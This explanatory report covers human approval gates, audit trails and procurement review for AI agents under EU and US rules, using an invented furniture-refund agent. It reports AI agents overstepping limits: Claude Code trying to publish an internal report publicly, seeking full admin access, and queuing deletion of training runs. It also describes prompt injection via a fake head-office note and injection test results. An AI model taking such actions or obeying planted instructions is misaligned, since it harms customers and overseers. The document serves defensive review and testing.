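# Human approval, audit trails and procurement review for high-risk AI systems and AI agents

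## Why AI review now covers data and behaviour as well as bias

Responsible AI is the usual name for the rules, tests and sign-offs an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems lawful, fair, safe and open to challenge. Companies, standards bodies and governments each define it slightly differently. In practice, somebody reviews a system before people rely on it, and somebody can check later what it did. Reviews began mostly as a search for bias, but they now also cover where a system sends data and what it does once it can act.

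The European Union's AI Act of 2024 supplies the standard names for two recurring roles in this subject, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer, though one company can be both.

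### The bias audit

Much of the early work tested whether a system made more mistakes about some groups of people than others. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of white ones. Two years later the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was about 35%, for darker-skinned women, while no program had an error rate above about 1% for lighter-skinned men. A company could use the same method in-house by running the finished system on people whose group it knows and comparing the error rates.

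Hiring has had a test for bias since 1978, when US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 27 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6, so the tool falls below the 0.8 threshold and fails. If it had passed 36 women, their rate would have been 24% and the ratio exactly 0.8, just enough to pass. This test is cruder than ProPublica's because it doesn't consider who would have done the job well, but that also makes it cheap for an employer to run.

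The version that passes the bias test may still be sending all 350 CVs, including home addresses, to an outside company that should not receive them and keeps them to train its own models. It may also have used a connection to the employer's email to write to the 254 unsuccessful applicants without authorisation, before any recruiter looked at the list. Neither problem changes the counts of 60 and 36, so recalculating the ratio would not reveal it.

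Government policy widened in the same way. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the American rules to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. That advocacy led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House issued in 2022 and which contributed to binding instructions for federal agencies. Protection from discrimination was one of the Blueprint's five principles, alongside safe and effective systems, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative.

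The Trump administration replaced the Biden instructions in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. The current text is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies run themselves. The document names seven factors that can create or worsen risk from the use of AI, including discrimination, unreliable output, using a tool for a purpose it was not built for, and deliberate manipulation of the input by outsiders. OMB also advises agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without express permission.

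Although AI review has widened overall, the Department of Homeland Security now gives bias less weight while keeping the rest of its review. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department cut or edited passages on promoting equity and on underserved communities when it revised its AI directive in September 2026. It kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance nearly unchanged.

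### An agent that issues refunds

The arrival of AI agents did the most to make the narrow audit look inadequate. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser, email or a payment system. Each request the agent makes to a tool, with its exact parameters, is a tool call. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next request. An organisation can therefore add a check before the software carries out a request.

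The rest of the discussion uses an invented example of an online furniture retailer whose agent reads customer messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that the table in order 118 arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the customer paid $640, and makes the tool call "refund order 118, $640", which the payment software executes. The model runs on an outside provider's servers, so every message and order record that the agent reads leaves the retailer's systems.

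The retailer should audit this agent for bias, since it might reject complaints in clumsy English more often than complaints in fluent English. But a fraudster could also send the agent a message containing a fake note from head office that tells it to refund somebody else's order to a new card. This is prompt injection, an attempt to divert an agent from its user's task with instructions hidden in content it reads. Comparing refund rates between groups would not reveal this attack, or how long the provider keeps customers' addresses.

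### What makes a system high-risk in the EU

It would be natural to guess that software able to pay out money unsupervised falls under the AI Act's stricter rules. It does not, or not for that reason. Under Article 6 of the Act there are two routes to high-risk status. One is for products: the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that comes under the EU's existing product-safety laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The other runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

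- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private services and essential public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is listed. Under essential services, the list covers eligibility for public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. It does not include furniture refunds, so the refund agent is not high-risk, however much damage it could do to the retailer's accounts.

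The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest official reading of Article 6 so far. Under the draft, classification under Annex III depends only on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The system's autonomy and the number of tools it has do not affect the classification, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent.

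If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for nearly any task and does not consistently rule out the listed high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the advertising suggests them. A deployer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, if a retailer has its agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, the agent is now assessing individuals' creditworthiness, which is a listed use. Under Article 25, the retailer may then take on a provider's duties for the system.

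In the European Commission's reading, the retailer's system is still high-risk if an employee approves each credit decision. A human approver does not change what the system is for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status.

Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. A program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify. Scoring or ranking the material goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and making a specific recommendation on a case goes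 beyond preparatory work. A system that profiles people, by evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work, never qualifies. The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities.

Whether a system is an agent matters when a provider claims the exemption. A provider might split a system into parts, one to extract the data, another to summarise it and another to score it, and claim the exemption for each. The European Commission assesses these parts as a whole, and does the same for agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another sentence in the draft is worded more loosely, and a cautious provider could read it as denying the exemption to any component of an agent. Under either reading, the exemption is relevant only if the system's purpose is on the Annex III list.

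All of this rests on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be unfinished. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy and so a weak source, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

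Duties for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for systems embedded in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the first duties were due to start.

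Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

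### High-impact AI in the US government

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but agencies of the federal government work under a comparable category for their own use of AI. OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
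- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and the hiring and firing of federal staff. An agency can rebut this presumption for a particular use by giving its chief AI officer written reasons.

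Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone who was not involved in the development must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must also monitor the system in use, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Users and the public must have a way to give feedback. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

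Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Nearly half of the 445 belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

How small that share is depends a good deal on the meaning of "principal basis". On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to encourage more use of AI in recruitment. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the agency concluded that using AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and analyse hiring figures is in most instances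 not high-impact. The agency argues that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official has supplied the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is no longer its principal basis.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in Alder's report that a tool may assess candidates, summarise them and recommend some over others, which obviously affects who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum practices. The objection seems right, and it can be taken further. OPM's exemption depends on officials actually reviewing independently. An agency would find out whether they do by training the operators and monitoring the results, but the exemption removes the duty to do either. OMB itself accepts that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

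The EU and a US agency can therefore classify the same applicant-scoring tool differently. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and scoring candidates on their likely performance is profiling, so the tool will be high-risk in the EU however carefully a recruiter checks it. In a US agency, that check may be the reason the tool is not high-impact.

Waivers loosen the American rules further. A chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must generally publish a summary. Homeland Security's new directive is broader, allowing its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, provided the waiver is consistent with law and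 government-wide policy. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained to Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. OMB's conditions should still apply where the department waives one of OMB's minimum practices, but it is not obvious that they cover a waiver of the department's own bans.

### Three moments of control

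An organisation using an AI system in any category can intervene before it buys or releases the system, before the system takes a risky action, and afterwards. The first two are approval gates, where something waits until an authorised reviewer allows it. At a release gate, the reviewer decides whether the system may go into use, and at an action gate, whether a single tool call may run. Afterwards, the organisation can use the audit trail, a record from which others can establish what the system did, on whose authority and with what result.

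At the release gate, the retailer decides what its agent can do. It can refuse the agent a refund tool, cap refunds at $100, or turn down a provider that insists on keeping customer messages. These are strong protections, since the agent cannot misuse a connection it does not have. When the retailer is buying the software, it makes these decisions alongside the security and legal checks it runs on any vendor. But reviewers judge only one version of a system, using the test messages they thought of. A fraudster will eventually write a message that no tester tried, and the provider may swap the model a month later. OMB calls a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading a "significant modification", and it requires agencies to set rules for reassessing a system after one.

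An action gate can catch a fault that testing missed if the fault is visible in the call itself. If the agent asks to send $640 to a card that never paid for order 118, a reviewer who sees both card numbers has a good chance of stopping it. Forty refunds of $15 to one swindler are harder to catch because each looks harmless alone. A gate on refunds also does not protect customers' data, which reached the provider's servers when the agent read the message, before it requested any refund. Some actions cannot wait for human approval. OMB's example is an automated safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm.

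A record can't stop the first bad refund, but a good one lets the retailer discover that the $15 refunds are related, try to recover the money and remove the agent's access to the refund tool before the forty refunds become four hundred. The retailer cannot recall an address that has already reached a stranger. Records also cover a kind of failure that an action gate misses, which OMB describes as an application that "silently declines to take an action". If the agent wrongly turns down the customer with the cracked table, it makes no refund call for a reviewer to hold. The retailer can find that customer only by going back through the messages the agent read and looking for refunds it should have requested but didn't.

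## Checking data handling and behaviour before release

Before the furniture retailer lets its refund agent answer real customers, its reviewers have to trace the data the agent handles, test its behaviour, record their findings, and decide whether to release it, in that order. Testers can't tell whether the agent opened too many records unless they know which ones it can open, and an executive can't responsibly approve a system that nobody has described.

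### Following the data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has drawn up a form companies can use to trace personal data through a system. In the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the board asks a company to follow the data from collection to deletion and to name every other firm that handles it.

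For the refund agent, the trail starts with the data it reads. Besides the customer's short message about the cracked table, the agent reads an order record that may contain their home address, phone number and past purchases. It needs only the item, the price and the payment method to settle the complaint. The EDPB wants a justification for each item of data, each recipient and each retention period, and a reviewer will probably find no justification for including the phone number. The retailer can fix this by having the order-lookup tool return only the three necessary fields, so that the model never receives the other data and can't leak it.

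The reviewer also needs to know whose permissions the agent inherits. An agent works through an account, and a developer in a hurry may give it an employee's login. With a customer-service manager's login, the agent can open whatever the manager can, which might include staff records and supplier contracts. A separate account with access only to orders and refunds prevents this. The retailer can also tie each conversation to the customer who started it, so that the lookup tool returns only that customer's orders, even if a message leads the model to request someone else's.

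Next, the messages and records travel to the model supplier. The reviewer should get written answers to several questions:

- Does the supplier keep messages after the model has answered, and for how long?
- Does it keep separate copies to detect abuse, and can its staff read them?
- Which subcontractors handle the data, and in which countries?
- When the retailer deletes a customer's record, does the supplier delete its copy too?

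The answers may differ between products from the same supplier, so the reviewer should ask about the exact product and account the agent will use. How far the retailer can rely on the answers depends on the contract.

A supplier that deletes every message after a month could still train a model on them before then. The EDPB's form covers this under secondary uses, where the company has to state whether anyone may use the data for another purpose and on what conditions. The retailer needs to settle this before it sends the first message, because removing one customer's address from a trained model is far harder than deleting it from a database.

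Finally, the reviewer lists the places where the agent can send something. These include the reply to the customer, the payment software, the order notes and the logs, which carry their own privacy risks. Unplanned routes are harder to list. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's own offices. Claude Code, its agent for programmers, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A data-flow diagram based on the design would have shown only the internal drive. If an agent has an open internet connection, the accurate entry under "recipients" is "anyone", unless software restricts the agent to a fixed list of destinations.

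The EDPB separates risks that exist even when a system works as designed from risks that arise when something breaks or someone attacks. A supplier keeping customers' addresses for years under its standard terms is a risk of the first kind, and a bug that puts one customer's address in another's reply is a risk of the second. A security team will usually look for the bug. Somebody also has to question the design, which the security team may not see as its job.

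### What EU law requires, and from whom

Two duties in the EU's AI Act and one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, cover parts of this review. They fall on different organisations, so a company can easily have one of these duties without the others.

| | Data governance (AI Act, Article 10) | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) |
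|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The provider of a high-risk system | The controller: whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers that assess people's credit or price their life or health insurance |
| Subject | Data for training, validating and testing the system | Personal data that the system handles | Harm to the people and groups that a particular use affects |
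| Refund agent | No | Probably, if it serves customers in the EU | No |
| Same agent, deciding who may pay by instalments | Yes, for whoever counts as the provider | Yes | Yes |

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 10 as it stands after the July 2026 amendments. A provider must be able to account for where its data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. It must also examine how the data was labelled and cleaned, what it is supposed to measure, which gaps it has, and whether it contains biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data sets must fit the system's purpose and adequately reflect the people it will assess, with as few errors and gaps as possible. A credit model trained on very few borrowers under 25 would probably fall short. Article 10 governs the data used to build and test the system,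 so a provider could comply fully while a deployer sends every applicant's file to a supplier that keeps it indefinitely. Deployers have a much smaller duty under Article 26, which requires them to make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Testing for bias can raise a privacy problem, since a company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July amendments widened the permission to use such data. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems, may now use it where strictly necessary to detect certain serious biases. The amendments don't oblige anyone to look for bias in this way.

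The GDPR assessment is broader. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all*, controllers have had to carry one out since 2018 when their use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. This test is separate from the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists the warning signs, including scoring people, large-scale processing, combining datasets, data about vulnerable people, new technology, and processing that keeps someone from exercising a right or using a service. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2017, two such signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The refund agent is new technology and, at a sizeable retailer, handles data on a large scale.

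The controller describes the data flows, gives a legal basis for each purpose, rates the risks and lists its safeguards. It must also show that the processing is necessary, with evidence on the alternatives it considered. This can be difficult for an AI project. A web form with a photo upload might handle most reports of cracked tables without sending any data to an outside supplier, and the retailer would have to explain why the form isn't good enough.

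The EDPB's form is voluntary. According to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, the consultation on it ran until 9 June 2026 and the form may become mandatory.

The fundamental rights assessment concerns the people on the receiving end. Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives in its amended form, requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
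- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups risk
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer completes the assessment before first use and sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The deployer can refer to sections of its GDPR assessment instead of repeating them. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from the Catalan network of data protection officers DPD en xarxa, combines both assessments in one document.

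Article 27 leaves out many private deployers. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score borrowers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it generally doesn't have to when it uses such a system to screen job applicants, although a job can matter to a person as much as a loan. Operators of critical infrastructure, including public bodies, are exempt for systems used in that area. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is only a minimum, and that national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before they deploy it.

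The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment starts on 2 December 2027, and the official template is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked for deployers willing to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

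### Testing what the agent does

A company could complete all of these assessments without sending its agent a hostile message. Security specialists have done more to catalogue what can go wrong when an agent acts. OWASP, a volunteer community known for ranking common software flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In its launch statement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and highlighted three threats: hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. Contributors quoted alongside it mention others, including memory poisoning and failures that spread between systems.

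A bias audit can find equal refund rates across groups even when an agent has behaved unsafely. Suppose a retailer's audit finds that its agent grants 80% of justified complaints, whether they are written in fluent or clumsy English. A fraudster may still have hijacked the agent with a fake note from head office. The agent may have misused its refund tool by refunding a whole dining set when one chair was broken, or read staff records through a manager's login while reaching a fair decision. The audit can miss these failures because it compares outcomes between groups of customers, and they lie in the steps the agent took or affect people who never wrote to it.

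The OWASP list also includes a design principle called least agency, which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. It extends an older rule in computer security, least privilege, which limits an account's access to what its user needs. Least privilege would give the refund agent its own account with narrow permissions. Least agency would also leave the model only the decisions it has to make. Ordinary software can find the order, look up the price and refund the card that paid. The model may only need to judge whether a message describes a damaged item and draft a reply. Even a fraudster who completely deceives the model can then get only a refund on an order they really placed.

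The fixed procedure makes the agent less flexible. It can't handle a customer who wants to return two of six chairs and get a discount for the delay, so that customer will have to wait for a person. If such requests are common, the retailer may reasonably decide that the task needs a freer agent, but it will then have more behaviour to test.

#### Scope

A scope test shows whether the agent did more than it was asked to do. The tester lists the tool calls that a routine task needs, then gives the agent that task in a copy of the retailer's systems where no real money moves. The cracked table task needs two calls, one to look up order 118 and one to refund $640 for it. The tester then compares the list with what the agent did. The agent fails if it also opened the customer's other orders or emailed the warehouse, even if it issued the right refund and would have passed a test of the final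 result alone.

Anthropic's internal cases suggest what such tests should cover. In one, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, during a long session, it tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cloud system runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Automated checks caught both. In the failed-upload case, the agent overstepped after the normal method stopped working. Testers should therefore cause failures deliberately, such as by switching off the refund tool or making the order lookup return an error, and watch what the agent tries next.

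#### Error

An agent can stay within its task and still decide complaints wrongly. To measure this, the retailer can run the agent on old complaints that its staff settled correctly and count the decisions that differ. It should count wrongful refusals as carefully as wrongful refunds, because only the refunds will show up later in the accounts.

For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the thresholds, but setting them before testing makes it harder to declare a disappointing result acceptable. The refund agent is outside the Act's high-risk rules, but the retailer can use the same method. Suppose it decides that no more than 1% of the agent's decisions may be wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.99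 to the power of n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 cases without an error would give the retailer 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. Two errors in 300 would not give it that confidence, because the observed rate would be 0.67% but the true rate could still be about 2%. These calculations assume that future complaints resemble past ones, but fraudsters will deliberately submit some that don't.

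#### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection test, the tester plants instructions in material that the agent will read and checks whether it follows them. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a public test for coding agents, shows the basic design. It has 45 tasks, 35 with planted instructions and 10 without. The agent works in an environment with no outside connection, where the testers have left dummy secrets to detect leaks. They record whether the agent resisted the instructions and whether it warned the user about them. Without the 10 harmless tasks, an agent that treated every file as an attack would get a perfect score despite being useless.

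Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This description fits prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it, and a provider of a high-risk agent would find it hard to argue that testing for it isn't required.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, measured how often prompt injections succeeded against two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It used 72 scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, which makes 720 attempts for each model in each mode. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Both products have a mode with automated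 review of the agent's actions, a form of action gate, and another that lets the agent run without it. Anthropic published these results:

| Product and mode | Models | Automated review | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Anthropic's latest models, averaged | No | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 5.83% |
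| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 19.03% |

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. The model did worse on tasks it carried out in a browser by looking at screenshots than on tasks where its tools returned text.

Automated review cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds. The test could hardly show an effect for Claude Code, because its models resisted nearly every attack without review. Most of the gap between the products therefore comes from the models. A buyer may be able to swap the model inside an agent and keep everything else, but shouldn't assume that the old test results still hold.

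Anthropic sells one of the two products, and it published the figures in an announcement explaining why auto mode would become the default. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic guarded against tuning the product to the test, but it doesn't remove the company's commercial interest in which results appear and how. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model that is not among those reported, so, as Anthropic points out, every model in the results faced attacks that were new to it. It is hard to tell whether this favoured Anthropic or its rival. Attacks that work on one Claude model might carry over more easily to its successors than to a rival's model, but the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 are also the ones Anthropic had most reason to fix in later models. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models under test, as a determined attacker would.

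None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were not independent, because each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times. Counted by scenario, the result is still consistent with attacks succeeding at least once in ten tries in about 4% of similar scenarios. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the result would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

The test's set-up and timing limit what a buyer can infer from it. Trajectory Labs used the same in-house software to connect both products to a browser, so it didn't test the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. The results apply to the versions available on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which could score differently.

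Later that month, an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). This and the earlier finding can both be true, because a fixed set of scenarios gives a rate only for those scenarios, while an attacker can keep looking for one method that works. The published rates give the furniture retailer a reason to prefer some models over others, but they can't replace a test with its own refund tool and the kind of messages its customers send. Even a good score on that test is no reason to let the agent pay money to a new card.

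### Writing it down

The people who sign off on the agent usually didn't run the tests, and the people who investigate it later may not have worked there at the time, so both depend on the documents. For high-risk systems, Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before release, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies. Under Article 13, the provider must also give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, and the human oversight it needs. Deployers then use this information in their own GDPR assessments.

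The refund agent has no such legal file, so the retailer might look for a standard form. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is working on one, numbered AI 300-1. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers one template for datasets and one for models. The model template's fields include intended use, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Both basic templates require an organisation to fill in only the field that identifies the dataset or model, so evaluation results are optional.

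The draft does not cover complete systems. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training produces, which excludes even a filter that checks the model's output before a user sees it. They leave complete systems to future work because, they explain, practice in documenting them is less mature. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center had asked for more on complete systems when NIST circulated an earlier outline.

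NIST's caution is understandable, since a standard written too early could entrench bad practices. But most of what a reviewer needs to know about an agent lies outside the model. Even a perfectly completed NIST form for the refund agent's model would not cover the refund tool, its $100 cap, the account the agent uses, or the customer records it can open. The retailer has to document those itself. It should record at least the exact model version, the standing instructions the agent receives, every tool and its limits, every recipient of data, and the test results, including failures.

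NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST will revise the text and then submit it to a standards body as a proposal. Any resulting standard will be voluntary.

### Deciding at the release gate

Before release, someone with authority approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. The EDPB's form has a box for each of these decisions and a fourth for consulting the privacy regulator. A company ticks the fourth box when it can't reduce the risks to an acceptable level but still wants to continue the project, or when national law requires the consultation.

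The form uses a risk level, normally the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. On a scale from 1 to 4, a trivial error that happens constantly (4 × 1) scores the same as a catastrophic leak that will almost never happen (1 × 4). A reviewer who ranks risks only by this score will miss the difference, yet the EDPB notes that a company may have to treat a risk as unacceptable because of its severity alone, however rare it is.

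For the refund agent, the most likely outcome is conditional approval. The retailer might require that the lookup tool return only three fields, that the supplier commit in writing not to train on customers' messages, that the payment software send refunds only to the card that paid, and that a person approve any refund above $100. On the EDPB's form, the processing may go ahead only after the company has met such conditions, which is stricter than the common practice of launching first and fixing problems later. The form also marks each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and a safeguard counts as implemented only if it works in live operation. The person deciding should check that column closely, because the first risk rating on the form may be based on safeguards that are still only planned.

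Article 26 of the AI Act rules out some releases whatever the test results. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that requires registration if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's database. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, so a launch date that leaves no time for this is unlawful.

The person who signs should be accountable for the consequences. The EDPB expects a responsible official, such as the managing director or chief executive, to approve the GDPR assessment formally. If the company has a data protection officer, the form records that person's advice and what management did about it, including any decision to overrule it. For a high-risk system, the provider also draws up a declaration of conformity with the AI Act and puts the CE mark on the system. The retailer would benefit from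 copying US agencies, which split the task between an independent reviewer and the official who accepts the risk. If the only person who can refuse the agent is the manager who promised it by Christmas, it is unlikely to be refused.

An approval covers the system as it was on the day it was signed. The EDPB lists changes in the processing or in its organisational or social context as reasons to reopen a GDPR assessment. A deployer must also update its fundamental rights assessment when any part of it goes out of date. For an agent, reasons to reassess should include a new model version, tool or data source, a higher spending limit, and new supplier terms. The retailer may not hear about a new model version unless it has asked for notice or fixed the version it uses. Rerunning the old scope, error and injection tests is the easiest way to find out what has changed.

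If using the agent to decide who may pay by instalments makes the retailer its provider, Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation and explain known failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider had already clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The retailer should check for such a clause before it changes the agent's purpose, because without the original provider's documents it may be unable to show that the system complies.

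An approval can also go out of date even if the system hasn't changed. A company that had approved Claude Code based on the July results would have had reason to review it again in late August, when Rehberger's attack became public. Someone at the company therefore has to follow security research on the products it uses and have the authority to suspend an agent during a new review.

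## How an approval gate works

One condition of the refund agent's release was that a person approve any refund above $100. The retailer enforces this with an action gate between the agent and the payment software. The cracked table cost $640, so a person has to approve its refund.

### From the tool call to the refund

Once the agent has written the tool call "refund order 118, $640", a complete gate works like this:

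1. The gate's software intercepts the call before it reaches the payment software.
2. It compares the call with the retailer's policy and finds that this refund needs approval.
3. It holds the call.
4. It shows the call to a customer-service manager, with the facts needed to judge it.
5. The manager approves or refuses.
6. The gate ties an approval to this order, this amount and this card.
7. The payment software pays the refund once.
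8. The gate records the call, the decision and the result.

The interception has to happen outside the model, through a fixed rule in the payment path that applies regardless of what messages the agent receives. If the retailer only writes "ask a manager before refunding more than $100" in the agent's standing instructions, the model decides whether to ask, and a fraudster's message might persuade it not to. The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as a browser in which a manager is still logged in to the payment site.

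*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for companies that build agents, recommends writing the policy in Cedar, a language for access rules, and enforcing it at the gateway that the agent's calls pass through. The gateway refuses any call that no Cedar rule permits, so if a developer adds a tool without telling the reviewers, the agent can't use it until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

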